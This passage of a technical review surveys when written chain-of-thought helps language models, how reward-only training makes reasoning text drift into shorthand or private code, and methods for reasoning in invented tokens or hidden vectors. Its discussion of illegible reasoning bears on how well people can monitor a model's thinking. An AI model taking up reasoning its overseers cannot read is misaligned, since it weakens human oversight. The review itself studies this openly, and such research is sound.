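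The rule also gives different results for different models. GPT-4 would have had to write down the middle step for most of the two-fact questions that Gemini 3 Pro answers immediately. If models' ability to reason without writing keeps growing as it did in Greenblatt's measurements, developers will have to repeat these tests for each new model.

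## When written reasoning helps and how training changes its language

Written reasoning requires one forward pass per token, so it is worth producing only where it improves the answers. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured where it helps. The researchers collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers, each between a model that wrote out its steps and one that answered directly, and also tested 14 models themselves on 20 sets of questions.

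In the published results, writing out the steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8 percent with written steps and 56.1 percent without. The team's own tests showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects, as much as 95 percent of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

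To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. Given a problem such as how many people were present if Courtney's count of 48 was 20 percent too high, the model first wrote a short Python program for the solution. It then either gave the result at once, worked through the program in writing, or passed it to software that ran it. In many cases, having the program accounted for little of the gain, and working through it in writing accounted for much more. Running the program with software usually did better still. The team calls chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such software. The benefit of working through the program in writing fits the results from complexity theory, because execution is the part of the work that most needs many operations in sequence.

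These were models from 2024 and earlier, mostly following an instruction to think step by step. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, and reasoning also helps some of these models answer factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared models with and without reasoning on FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several facts. With reasoning, GPT-5 rose from 14.6 to 64.9 percent correct, but Claude Sonnet 4 rose only from 50.4 to 52.8 percent.

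Part of GPT-5's gain came from attempting more questions. It attempted 25 percent of them without reasoning and 80 percent with it. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted also rose, from 58 to 81 percent. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 12.6 to 22.4 percent, but its wrong answers also rose, from 29.1 to 48.1 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted therefore rose only from about 30 to 32 percent.

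Otherwise, the newer studies mostly agree with the 2024 result. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarizes a benchmark in which reasoning generally helped with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games but gave little or no benefit in 72 other domains. The gain also depends on how good the model already is. In *BeyondBench* (2025), more reasoning improved weak models' results on hard tasks by 24 to 44 percent, but OpenAI's o3 gained less than 4 percent.

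The extra text gives a model a chance to recover from mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on benchmarks requiring a lot of reasoning, when a response contained a detectable failure, models trained to reason reached the right answer 2.3 to 2.7 times as often as ordinary versions. But on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, the ordinary versions recovered better.

### Tasks where writing makes answers worse

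Psychologists have found that people do worse at some tasks when they put their thoughts into words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) adapted six such tasks for AI models. On three of them, most models also did worse when they wrote out their reasoning.

In the first task, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them. Each wrong string differed from a correct one by one letter. In the second, it saw a face and had to pick out the same person from five pictures. In the third, it had to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten vehicles, but the license plate identified every vehicle.

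| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging strings (% correct, guessing gives 50) | 87.5 → 64.4 | 70.7 → 62.7 | 65.9 → 67.7 |
| Matching faces (% correct, guessing gives 20) | 64.0 → 51.2 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 97.8 → 94.8 |
| Learning labels (rounds needed, at most 15) | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |

The first figure in each pair is without written reasoning and the second is with it. The most often quoted loss, 36.3 points, is larger than any of these, but it comes from comparing two different models. On a sample of the string problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0 percent answering directly, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7 percent. Liu and colleagues could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so they could not test how it would score without it. GPT-4o's own drop of 23.1 points on the full set is better evidence.

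The face task clearly illustrates the argument that language is too narrow a channel. Liu and colleagues chose five candidates who all matched the same description of race, gender, age group, eye color, and hair length, color and type, so a description at that level could not tell them apart. The models could still draw on the pictures through attention, yet all six scored lower after writing. For one of them, the drop could easily have been chance.

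The vehicle task is different because its solution is easy to put into words. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o learned all ten labels by the second or third round. With written reasoning, it stayed at about eight out of ten even after 15 rounds, apparently because it kept looking for a general rule. When Liu and colleagues told it to match license plates, the gap disappeared. The model had been writing out the wrong method, so the problem was its reasoning habits rather than language.

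On the other three tasks, the human pattern did not carry over:

- **Logical consistency.** People get worse at noticing that two statements conflict if they first explain how both could be true. GPT-4o went from 53.2 to 93.9 percent on one set of such pairs after writing. The people in the original experiment had no training in logic, while models have read a great deal of it. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did get somewhat worse on the pairs taken from existing datasets.
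- **Tilting cups.** People judge better how far a cup can tilt before it spills if they imagine moving it. Writing made no significant difference to the models, which probably have no such sense of movement to lose.
- **Choosing an apartment.** People choose badly when they deliberate over dozens of facts that they saw only briefly. Models can reread every fact, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 81 to 95 percent when the best apartment was clearly ahead. Llama 3.1 70B got much worse, but mainly because it often failed to give an answer at all.

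Human psychology is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to when written reasoning hurts performance. As a check, Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples from Sprague's comparisons, and none showed as large an average drop in performance as their six tasks.

Ignoring subtle statistical patterns can also be useful. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the string result and suggests that tests of implicit bias may rely on the same kind of learned association. Reasoning reduced that bias by up to 91 percent in some settings. So when written reasoning overrides a quick association, it is a loss only if the association was a good one.

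### Reasoning for too long

Even on tasks where written steps help, too many can lower accuracy. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then falls. Part of that fall may be due to difficulty rather than length, because harder problems lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) compared areas of mathematics and found that longer reasoning often went with lower accuracy, but difficulty may partly explain this result too.

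*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews research on how this happens. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that wrong responses contained 225 percent more tokens than right ones and 418 percent more changes of approach, so models often abandoned a line of thought too early rather than pursuing one too long. Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the best length for written reasoning gets shorter as models become more capable. If that holds generally, stronger models will write less for a given problem even if they never switch to reasoning in vectors. They might still write as much overall, since people will give them harder problems.

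Reasoning still makes newer models worse at some tasks, mainly those that need little reasoning. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual letters, Qwen3.6-27B did worse at recognizing palindromes when it reasoned first, and reasoning made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B. Part of the suggested cause is that reasoning makes the format of a model's answers vary more, which matters when the model was already almost always right. *BrainBench* (2026) found that long reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker really means but hurt on some trick questions where the model's first answer was correct. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), long reasoning was associated with failure on tests of inferring what other people believe, and limiting its length helped. These studies use different tasks from Liu's, so we can't tell from them whether the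 losses found in 2024 have shrunk.

Developers are already shortening their models' output. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on an internal test of professional projects while using 22 percent fewer output tokens. The company doesn't say how much of that reduction came from the reasoning and how much from the final answers. Shorter reasoning may only be less repetitive, but it may also leave out information a person would need to follow it.

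### How rewards change the wording

Much of the training that teaches models to reason at length rewards only the final answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the program checks nothing else, a correct answer reached through gibberish gets the same reward as one reached through clear reasoning.

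DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, is the best-known example. The company trained it this way without first giving it examples of good reasoning to imitate. Its chains of thought were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek found that rewarding the model for keeping to one language made the text more readable but slightly lowered the model's performance. Bilingual people also mix languages, so the mixing is not necessarily a departure from human language.

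OpenAI's models have produced stranger text. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that o3 used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" oddly in its reasoning. The same year, METR found a passage of GPT-5's reasoning that contains the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" among stray quotation marks, followed by the clear "Now final code steps".

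Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, try to explain such text mathematically. They define a model's drift as the average, over many prompts, of

Σ *P*(*z*, *y*) ln [*P*(*z*, *y*) / *π*(*z*, *y*)].

Here *P* is the probability that human writing would contain reasoning *z* followed by answer *y*, and *π* is the probability that the model would produce them. Drift is zero when the two probabilities match and grows when the model almost never writes things that people often write. Sullivan and Koller prove that imitating a fixed set of examples limits how large drift can become, while rewarding only correct answers sets no limit. They prove only what training permits, not that drift will occur.

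Their other main theorem is that any limit on drift also limits the highest reward a model can reach. The theorem does not establish their conclusion that developers may have to choose between readable reasoning and performance, because the measure of drift also counts changes in the answers. Suppose people get a problem right 60 percent of the time and otherwise give one particular wrong answer. A model that gets it right 99 percent of the time has a drift of about 1.2, even if its reasoning for each answer reads exactly like that of people who gave the same answer. If the model is wrong only once in a million attempts, its drift is 4.9, and drift grows without limit as the model improves further, even if its reasoning stays in clear English.

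Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that on a problem people usually fail, a model that kept writing as people do would have to give wrong reasoning and then a right answer, so its words must have changed meaning. But the model could instead write correct reasoning in ordinary words, which people could still read even though they rarely produce it themselves. Sullivan and Koller also acknowledge that a model may need very little drift to reach a useful level of performance.

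In their experiments, a model's language drifted mainly when it had to learn something it could not already do. When it already had a suitable method, training could just make it use that method more often. Models trained separately from the same starting model and data also developed different habits of language. In one example, a small Llama model solving a problem about a dog confused the cost of the dog with the cost of grooming it. If large models drift in the same way, even a closely related model might misread their reasoning.

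### Shorthand, private code and noise

Strange text can have three causes. The model may be compressing ordinary language, as people do in notes. It may be giving words its own meanings, in effect writing in a private code. Or the text may be noise that has no effect on the answer.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it gave developers advice that suggests the model compresses the language of its reasoning. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI's guide says that on longer tasks the model can carry abbreviations, jargon or shorthand from its reasoning, or from other agents, into its final answers. OpenAI recommends telling the model to write for someone who has not been following its progress. This suggests that the model can translate its own shorthand, but it doesn't show what the rest of its reasoning looks like.

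Researchers can also compress reasoning on purpose. *ORION* (2025) trains models to reason in "Mentalese", a notation inspired by Fodor's language of thought, where each step is a named operation and an expression. It claims to make reasoning 10 to 20 times shorter without losing accuracy. Unfamiliar language is not always shorter, though. Sullivan and Koller quote a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which an online translator turns into "Only owners can merge".

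To tell the three causes apart, a researcher could replace a strange passage, let the model continue, and see whether its answers change. The table shows the expected result for each cause.

| If the passage is | Replaced by the same number of dots | Replaced by an outsider's plain-English version |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Answers get worse | Little change |
| Private code | Answers get worse | Answers get worse, unless the outsider has learned the code |
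| Noise | Little change | Little change |

Sullivan and Koller describe work by Jose (2025), which found that removing the illegible parts of models' reasoning considerably reduced their performance. This is evidence that the illegible parts aren't pure noise. But removing text also removes positions where the model can compute, and even filler such as dots can help a model, so the result doesn't prove that the words themselves meant anything to the model.

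*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures the effect of each step more precisely by stopping a model after the step, letting it continue many times from there, and counting how often it reaches the right answer. If 40 of 100 continuations succeed before a step and 75 succeed after it, the step mattered, however odd it looks. A fluent sentence that leaves the number at 40 did not help. This method can find the passages that matter, but finding out what they mean requires a separate test, such as replacing one odd word throughout and checking whether the answers change consistently.

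### Reasoning in invented symbols

In *Thinking Without Words*, a team at IBM (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) added 64 new, meaningless tokens to a model's vocabulary and trained it to reason by writing up to 128 of them before its answer. For a problem about a car journey, the model's whole chain of thought might be "C AE F A BB D" and a few more such labels.

The model has not been trained on these tokens, so nothing it has learned leads it to put useful information in them. The team therefore began with problems that came with written reasoning and answers. It placed a string of random new tokens between the reasoning and the answer, and changed the attention mechanism so that the answer could draw on the problem and the new tokens but not on the written reasoning. Anything useful in that reasoning could reach the answer only through the positions of the new tokens, so training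 pushed the model to store it there.

The model then produced the new tokens from the problem alone and trained on its own strings paired with correct answers. The team ran both stages three times, replacing the random strings with the model's own after the first round. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, with another language model scoring the responses. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The average number of tokens, including the final answer, is in parentheses.

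| Test | Before training | Trained to reason in words | Trained to reason in new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 82.4 (1,205) | 92.6 (1,671) | 90.8 (144) |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 51.1 (527) | 58.1 (735) | 58.8 (171) |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 52.4 (322) | 58.4 (496) | 60.8 (225) |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 44.9 (767) | 51.5 (1,382) | 50.5 (174) |
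| AIME 2025 (harder mathematics) | 23.3 (3,981) | 25.6 (9,343) | 24.4 (3,438) |

On the first four tests, the new tokens gave about the same results as words, with far less text. AIME is weaker evidence because the model probably did much of its reasoning in its final answer. It could write at most 128 of the new tokens, so more than 3,300 of the 3,438 tokens must have been ordinary text in that answer. The team also tested the models with Qwen's "thinking mode" switched off, so the results don't show whether the method can match reasoning at full length.

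The new tokens do more than give the model extra positions to compute in. A model trained with identical "pause" tokens instead scored 78.6 percent on MATH-500, below the untrained model. When the team shuffled the new tokens, accuracy fell from 90.6 to 82.8 percent, so their order carries information. The team also found that the model used a few tokens very often and most rarely, as people do with words. They interpret this as a sign of a learned "reasoning language", but this pattern is weaker evidence than the shuffling result, because many processes unrelated to language also produce it, including random typing.

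A model can therefore reason in discrete symbols without using human language, and choosing among fixed options might still protect it against small errors. The symbols probably don't carry all the information, since 128 choices among 64 tokens hold at most 768 bits and later positions can also use the vectors computed at earlier ones. The model also depended on human language to learn to use the symbols. When the team skipped the first stages and used reinforcement learning alone, accuracy on MATH-500 was 82.0 percent, no better than before training. The model's reasoning can be read as a string of symbols, but nobody has yet worked out what any of them mean.

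## Models trained to reason in vectors instead of words

A model that reasons in invented tokens still has to pick one symbol from a list at every step. Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", removes that requirement. A team led from Meta introduced it in December 2024 in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), which presents it as a simple change to an ordinary language model.

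### How Coconut works

The model switches between two modes. In language mode it writes tokens as usual. In latent mode its last hidden state becomes the next input, and the program skips scoring and choosing a token. The hidden state can serve as an input because it is a list of the same length as an embedding. A special marker after the question starts latent mode, and another ends it. Hao's team tried training a small classifier to decide when to stop, but a fixed number of vectors worked about as well, so they used that.

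The harder part is getting the model to put anything useful in the vectors. One practice problem concerns John, who cuts his grass back to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4. It grows half an inch a month, each cut costs $100, and the question is what he pays in a year. The written solution has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2, 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4, 12 ÷ 4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300. Training on it proceeds in stages:

1. The model learns to write all four steps and the answer.
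2. Two vectors replace the first step, and the model writes the other three.
3. Four vectors replace the first two steps.
4. Six vectors replace the first three steps.
5. The six vectors stay, the last written step goes, and the model writes only the answer.

At every stage, training scores the model only on the text that remains, so the first two vectors only have to help the model write what comes next. They don't have to contain "4 − 2 = 2", and in principle the model could learn a better way of representing the step than people have.

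### What the vectors contributed

The main experiments tested the small version of GPT-2 on grade-school mathematics and on a logic task that the team designed to require planning. Each logic problem lists statements such as "Every terpus is a brimpus" and then asks a question such as whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus, so guessing would be right half the time. To work out the answer, the model has to find the chain of statements, typically about four, that connects Tom to one of the two options, among about 36 statements that mostly lead elsewhere.

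| Training | Mathematics (% correct) | Planning-like logic (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's stages, with identical "pause" tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |

Coconut also generated fewer tokens and vectors per logic problem, about 14 compared with 49 tokens for written reasoning. In mathematics, it generated about 8 compared with 25. On the same chip, a mathematics problem took 0.09 seconds with Coconut and 0.26 seconds with written reasoning.

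Nearly all of the gain on the logic task came from the training schedule, which taught the model to manage without written steps. The table's middle rows include a model that went through the same stages without vectors and scored 95.5 percent. This undermines the best-known evidence that vectors plan better than words. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computing capacity may not be the limiting factor on this task. The mathematics result is better evidence for vectors, which added 10 points over pause tokens, but Coconut still scored almost 9 points below written reasoning.

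The team also examined what the vectors represented by making the model switch back to words partway through its reasoning. In one logic problem, after a single vector, the model spread its probability over four possible next concepts, with the highest share, 33 percent, on "lempus". After two vectors, it gave 87 percent to "rorpus", which is on a different branch. The model had evidently not committed to "lempus", as we would expect if a vector can represent several places in a network at once. But models without vectors did almost as well, so keeping the branches open can't have mattered much to the score.

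Coconut's benefit shrank in larger models. On mathematics, it raised GPT-2's accuracy by 17.6 points over answering directly. It raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 26.0 to 31.7 percent, and that of one with 8 billion only from 42.2 to 43.6 percent. Hao's team suggests that more training on language makes it harder to switch a model to reasoning in vectors. The Llama runs used one vector per step instead of two, and much shorter training, so size may not fully explain the difference.

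### Giving each vector a target

Later methods are mostly designed to give the model more guidance on what its vectors should contain. CODI, from 2025, drops Coconut's training stages. A version of the model that reasons in writing acts as a teacher, and training pushes the vector model's hidden states just before the answer toward the teacher's. The reasoning vectors before that point still have no targets of their own.

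In *MUX*, Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) cut the written solution into short stretches and train each vector so that it can be converted back into its stretch. To preserve the order of the tokens as well as their identity, they give each token a weight 10 percent lower than the one before it. For the three tokens "5+5", the weights are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, or 37, 33 and 30 percent of the total. The vector's training target is then 67 percent "5" and 33 percent "+". For "55+" the split would be 70 and 30 percent, and for "+55" it would be 63 and 37. With equal weights, all three stretches would have the same target.

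The next table gives accuracy on grade-school mathematics after training on solutions written as equations. CODI and MUX both use six vectors.

| Model | Answers only | CODI | MUX | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1 | 43.7 | 48.1 | 44.1 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 30.9 | 55.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 38.3 | 60.8 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 39.5 | 61.1 | 68.1 | 71.7 |

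Reasoning in vectors can therefore still work at 8 billion parameters, though Coconut's results might suggest otherwise. MUX did better than the other vector methods in all 32 combinations of model, training set and test, and better than written steps in 15 of them. Some of those wins came on tests unlike the training data. On a different set of word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model got 80.1 percent, against 73.1 percent for written steps. MUX also did well on a search task, a version of the Game of 24 in which the model must say whether five cards can make 24. It got 88.7 percent right, against 84.3 percent for written steps.

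These results are encouraging, but the evidence is narrow. The figures for the two largest models come from single runs, and the team lacked the resources to train those models on solutions written in sentences. The problems also need only a few short equations, which six vectors can cover fairly easily.

### Where short problems mislead

*Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026) tests what happens when the written solutions look more like those of a real reasoning model. It compares CODI with a new method that turns each group of two, three or four tokens in the solution into one vector by averaging their embeddings. When solving a problem, the model trained this way predicts the tokens in the next group, averages their embeddings, and uses the average as its next input.

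A 1-billion-parameter Llama model got 61.9 percent of grade-school problems right when it wrote out its reasoning, 53.0 percent with CODI and 53.3 percent with averaged pairs. Those solutions were bare equations averaging about 27 tokens. When the solutions were in sentences, averaging 70 tokens, the model got 53.7, 47.8 and 43.5 percent right, respectively. On harder competition-style problems, whose solutions ran to about 350 tokens, a small Qwen model got about 53 percent right when it wrote out its reasoning and between 12 and 15 percent with either vector method.

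CODI may have failed partly because it had to fit 350 tokens of work into at most 20 vectors. But the model that averaged tokens in pairs, which only halves the length, failed just as badly. That model usually chose suitable words but made arithmetic mistakes, such as dropping a sign or a digit. It had to build on its own faulty vectors, whereas in training it had always continued from correct ones. Averaging over more tokens did much less harm on a set of common-sense questions, where few answers depend on an exact symbol.

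The result fits the argument that picking tokens removes small errors before they build up. It comes from models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics only, so it does not show what larger models could do. It does mean good scores on grade-school equations are a poor guide to whether a method would work on long problems. MUX has not yet been tested on long problems, and its best results are on short solutions, where the other methods also looked competitive.

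The same study found that over half of the 385,000 training problems reduce to just 100 structures. When the researchers left some structures out of training, CODI solved 27 percent of unfamiliar three-step problems and 14 percent of four-step ones, while the averaging method solved 43 and 24 percent. A model can evidently do well on the usual tests by learning common patterns of calculation.

### Whether the vectors are working memory

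If a model reasons in its vectors, replacing them should change its answers. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) tested this in chess, before and after reinforcement learning.

Kshirsagar started with Qwen3-14B, trained on 12,002 chess positions, each paired with a good move from the engine Stockfish and a five-part commentary on king safety, checks, captures, threats and improvements. Kshirsagar then followed Coconut's schedule, replacing the parts one at a time with two vectors each. The model made legal moves in 46 percent of test positions with one part replaced, 48 percent with two and 19 percent with three, and Kshirsagar stopped there. The model used in the rest of the study has two parts replaced, so it uses four vectors and still writes the other three parts in words.

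In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a program penalized illegal moves and false claims of checkmate, and otherwise scored each move by how much worse it was than Stockfish's. After 150 rounds, the share of legal moves rose from 48 to 61 percent, and false claims of checkmate fell from 19 in 100 positions to none. But the model did not learn to play better, and throughout training it found Stockfish's preferred move about 10 percent of the time, which Kshirsagar estimates is close to what random legal moves would achieve.

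The test replaced the four vectors in five ways, and the table shows the percentage of legal moves for each. The 58 percent in the first row comes from a new run of the model that had scored 61 percent.

| What fills the four positions | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48 | 58 |
| One average vector, the same for every board | 48 | 58 |
| Random vectors of normal size | 48 | 60 |
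| Nothing (the positions are gone) | 44 | 57 |
| Blank padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Vectors of zeros | 1 | 9 |

The model did just as well when its vectors were replaced with an average vector, which holds no information about the particular board. The original vectors held almost none either. Both before and after reinforcement learning, vectors from different boards had a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Replacing the vectors with zeros made performance collapse, but the model had never been given a list of zeros as input. Random vectors did no harm, so the collapse isn't evidence that the model was using information in its vectors.

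Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning improved the model's weights, not its use of the vectors as a scratchpad. This seems right for this model, but it is less clear how far it applies to others. The model played chess badly, so it may have had little useful intermediate work to store, and it could have put anything it did need in the three parts it still wrote in words. The result also comes from only one training run. A comparison model that reasoned entirely in writing made legal moves 52 percent of the time after reinforcement learning, but the nine-point difference between the two models, measured on 100 positions, could easily be chance.

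In mathematics the vectors seem to matter more. Kshirsagar describes a similar test of a system called Switch, on problems it had solved using vectors. Replacing the vectors with random ones lowered its score by 9.5 points out of 100, skipping them lowered it by 19, and replacing them with zeros lowered it by 67. So the content of the vectors made a difference, though the system still solved nine problems in ten with random ones. Coconut's vectors also helped with arithmetic, but hardly at all with logic. Models relied on written steps when they couldn't reach the answer without them, and the same may be true of vectors.

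Other studies disagree about what such vectors contain. One found that CODI alternates between storing a result and computing with it. A later study found the same alternation in comparison models that lacked CODI's loop or its training schedule, so the pattern alone doesn't show that CODI uses the vectors to reason. Researchers may be able to read a vector that the model never uses.

### Looping inside a pass

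Looped models instead keep ordinary tokens and do more wordless computation before producing each one. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built one with 3.5 billion parameters in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Two entry layers turn the text into vectors, four middle layers run repeatedly, and two exit layers turn the final state into scores for the next token. With *r* loops the model is 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers deep, so 32 loops give it 132 layers, although it stores only eight.

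Two details keep the loop stable. The middle layers receive the entry layers' output again on every loop, so the state can't drift away from the question. The state also starts as random numbers, which encourages the model to settle on the same result whatever those numbers are. In training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of about 32, so the model would learn to work with few loops or many. To save memory, the training software traced each error back through only the last eight loops.

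More loops made the model more accurate, and its accuracy kept improving for longer on grade-school mathematics than on easier elementary science questions. It solved none of the mathematics problems with one loop and about 35 to 42 percent with 32, depending on how strictly the answer format was graded. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of looping, because the model had rarely trained with so few loops and could hardly produce sensible text with one. The model also wrote out its steps on this test, so looping added to its written reasoning rather than replacing it. At the maximum number of loops, the model did as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters, but it did not necessarily perform as well.

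*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a later example trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Geiping's team used. Its two versions have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and each runs its whole stack of layers up to four times. The team reports that they match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. This saves memory for parameters more than computation, since running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes roughly as much arithmetic as running 10 billion once.

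Ouro can also stop early on easy tokens. After each loop, a small extra component estimates the chance that the model should stop there. If it gives 20 percent after the first loop and 50 percent after the second, the combined chance of having stopped by then is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, the model would produce its token after two loops. Without a correction, the component learns to use all four loops every time, because later loops do slightly better and so get more of the training, which improves them further. The team counters this by rewarding the component for spreading the probability of stopping across the loops.

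In controlled experiments, looped and ordinary models stored the same amount of knowledge, about 2 bits per parameter, but the looped models were much better at combining facts. This is expected from the limits of a single pass, since a looped model can take a fact found in its upper layers back to the lower ones and look up another.

Looping takes extra time and can take extra memory when the model runs. As *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out, each loop has to wait for the one before, and standard software stores a separate set of attention vectors for each loop. With 32 loops, the middle layers need 32 times as much memory per token for these vectors. Geiping and colleagues count lower memory use as an advantage of looping, because a model that thinks between tokens needs a shorter text. Whether looping saves memory overall depends on how many tokens the loops save and whether the loops can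 share their stored vectors.

### Puzzle solvers without words

Some looped networks never learn a language. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) presents the Tiny Recursive Model, a simpler successor to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. It has two layers and about 7 million parameters, a quarter as many as the earlier model. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working vectors. In each round it updates the vectors six times, using the puzzle, the draft and the vectors themselves, and then uses them to revise the draft. It can go through dozens of rounds before giving its final answer. It solved 87 percent of very hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 55 percent for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

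Both networks also attempted ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver gets two tries to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The Tiny Recursive Model solved about 45 percent of the 400 public evaluation tasks. BDH-CQ, a 150-million-parameter model that the company Pathway announced in August 2026, solved 29.5 percent of the same tasks.

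Large language models now do far better. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) a verified score of 97.5 percent for the Anthropic model of that name. But the comparison is weak evidence about whether models reason better in words or in vectors. The foundation verifies scores on tasks that it keeps from the public, not on the 400 public ones. The Tiny Recursive Model was also trained on the worked examples from each evaluation task, in up to a thousand versions with the colors changed or the grid turned. It learned a separate label for every task, so it would need more training before it could attempt a new one. A large language model first sees the examples during the test, but it has had far more training of other kinds and has thousands of times as many parameters.

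The small solvers show how much a network can do on a puzzle by revising a draft answer without using words. They have not shown that this ability carries over to other tasks. A Tiny Recursive Model trained on Sudoku can't use what it learned to solve a maze, let alone answer a legal question. Language models can apply the same methods to all three, partly because their training text covers all three.

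### Why vector reasoning is hard to scale

The oldest obstacle is slow training. A model has to compute its vectors one after another, whereas it can train on every token of a written solution at once. Coconut needs seven sequential passes per training problem when it uses six vectors, and would need 351 if it used 350.

Newer methods avoid computing the vectors one at a time during training. One method averages the embeddings of known tokens, which makes all the vectors available at once, and a training step takes about half as long as with CODI. But the model trains on perfect vectors and later has to use the ones it generates itself. One version of MUX starts with rough guesses for 24 vectors and improves them all together in three rounds. It reached 58.0 percent on the grade-school problems with the 1-billion Llama model, slightly better than with six vectors computed in sequence. However,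 three rounds provide much less serial depth than 24 steps would, and serial depth is the main thing that vectors are supposed to add. The grade-school problems may be too short to show the effect of this reduced depth.

The lack of examples of good vector reasoning is harder to fix because, as Zou and colleagues note, there is no direct way to specify what a model's next vector should have been. Every successful version of Coconut's approach described here starts from written solutions. MUX relies on them most heavily, making each vector stand for a particular stretch of text. This makes training much easier, and even without CODI's teacher, MUX got the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 48.7 percent. But it also gives up part of the original aim. A vector that can be converted back into "60/2=30" is a compressed form of notation, and training a model this way does little to encourage it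 to discover methods that people can't write down.

Reinforcement learning could in principle supply what the examples lack, since it rewards results without prescribing a method. But it works by comparing varied attempts at the same problem. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, and training makes the tokens in the first attempt more likely and those in the others less likely. Written tokens are chosen at random, but Coconut's vectors are not, so all four attempts at a problem contain identical vectors and differ only in the text that follows. Training therefore has no differing vectors to compare, and no probability of a vector to raise.

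The results so far reflect this. According to Kshirsagar, one group found that reinforcement learning did not improve a Coconut-style model, and the chess model improved without using its vectors. Kshirsagar also tried adding the missing randomness by having the model pick each thought at random from its 20 most likely tokens, with an approximate method for passing corrections back through the choice. Legal moves rose only from 44 to 50 percent, compared with 61 percent with fixed vectors, and 15 false claims of checkmate remained. The approximation may explain these weak results. This version also moves back toward reasoning in words, because each thought is again a token from the model's vocabulary.

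Looped models avoid most of these problems. They learn from ordinary text, so they need no examples of wordless reasoning. Each loop processes every position at once, so training takes at most a few dozen sequential rounds, however long the text is. And because they still write tokens, their attempts at a problem vary. Yet reinforcement learning did not significantly improve Ouro either. Its developers blamed this partly on the model having little room left to improve and partly on software that could not easily handle a different number of loops for each token. *LoopRPT* (2026) proposes a form of reinforcement learning for looped models that rewards them for correctly predicting what comes next in ordinary text.

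## Whether leading developers are moving away from written reasoning

On September 1, 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built Astra, its new flagship model, with recurrent depth. Such a model still writes tokens but runs some of its layers several times before each one. According to Hashim, the report relied on an unnamed source "with knowledge of Astra's development".

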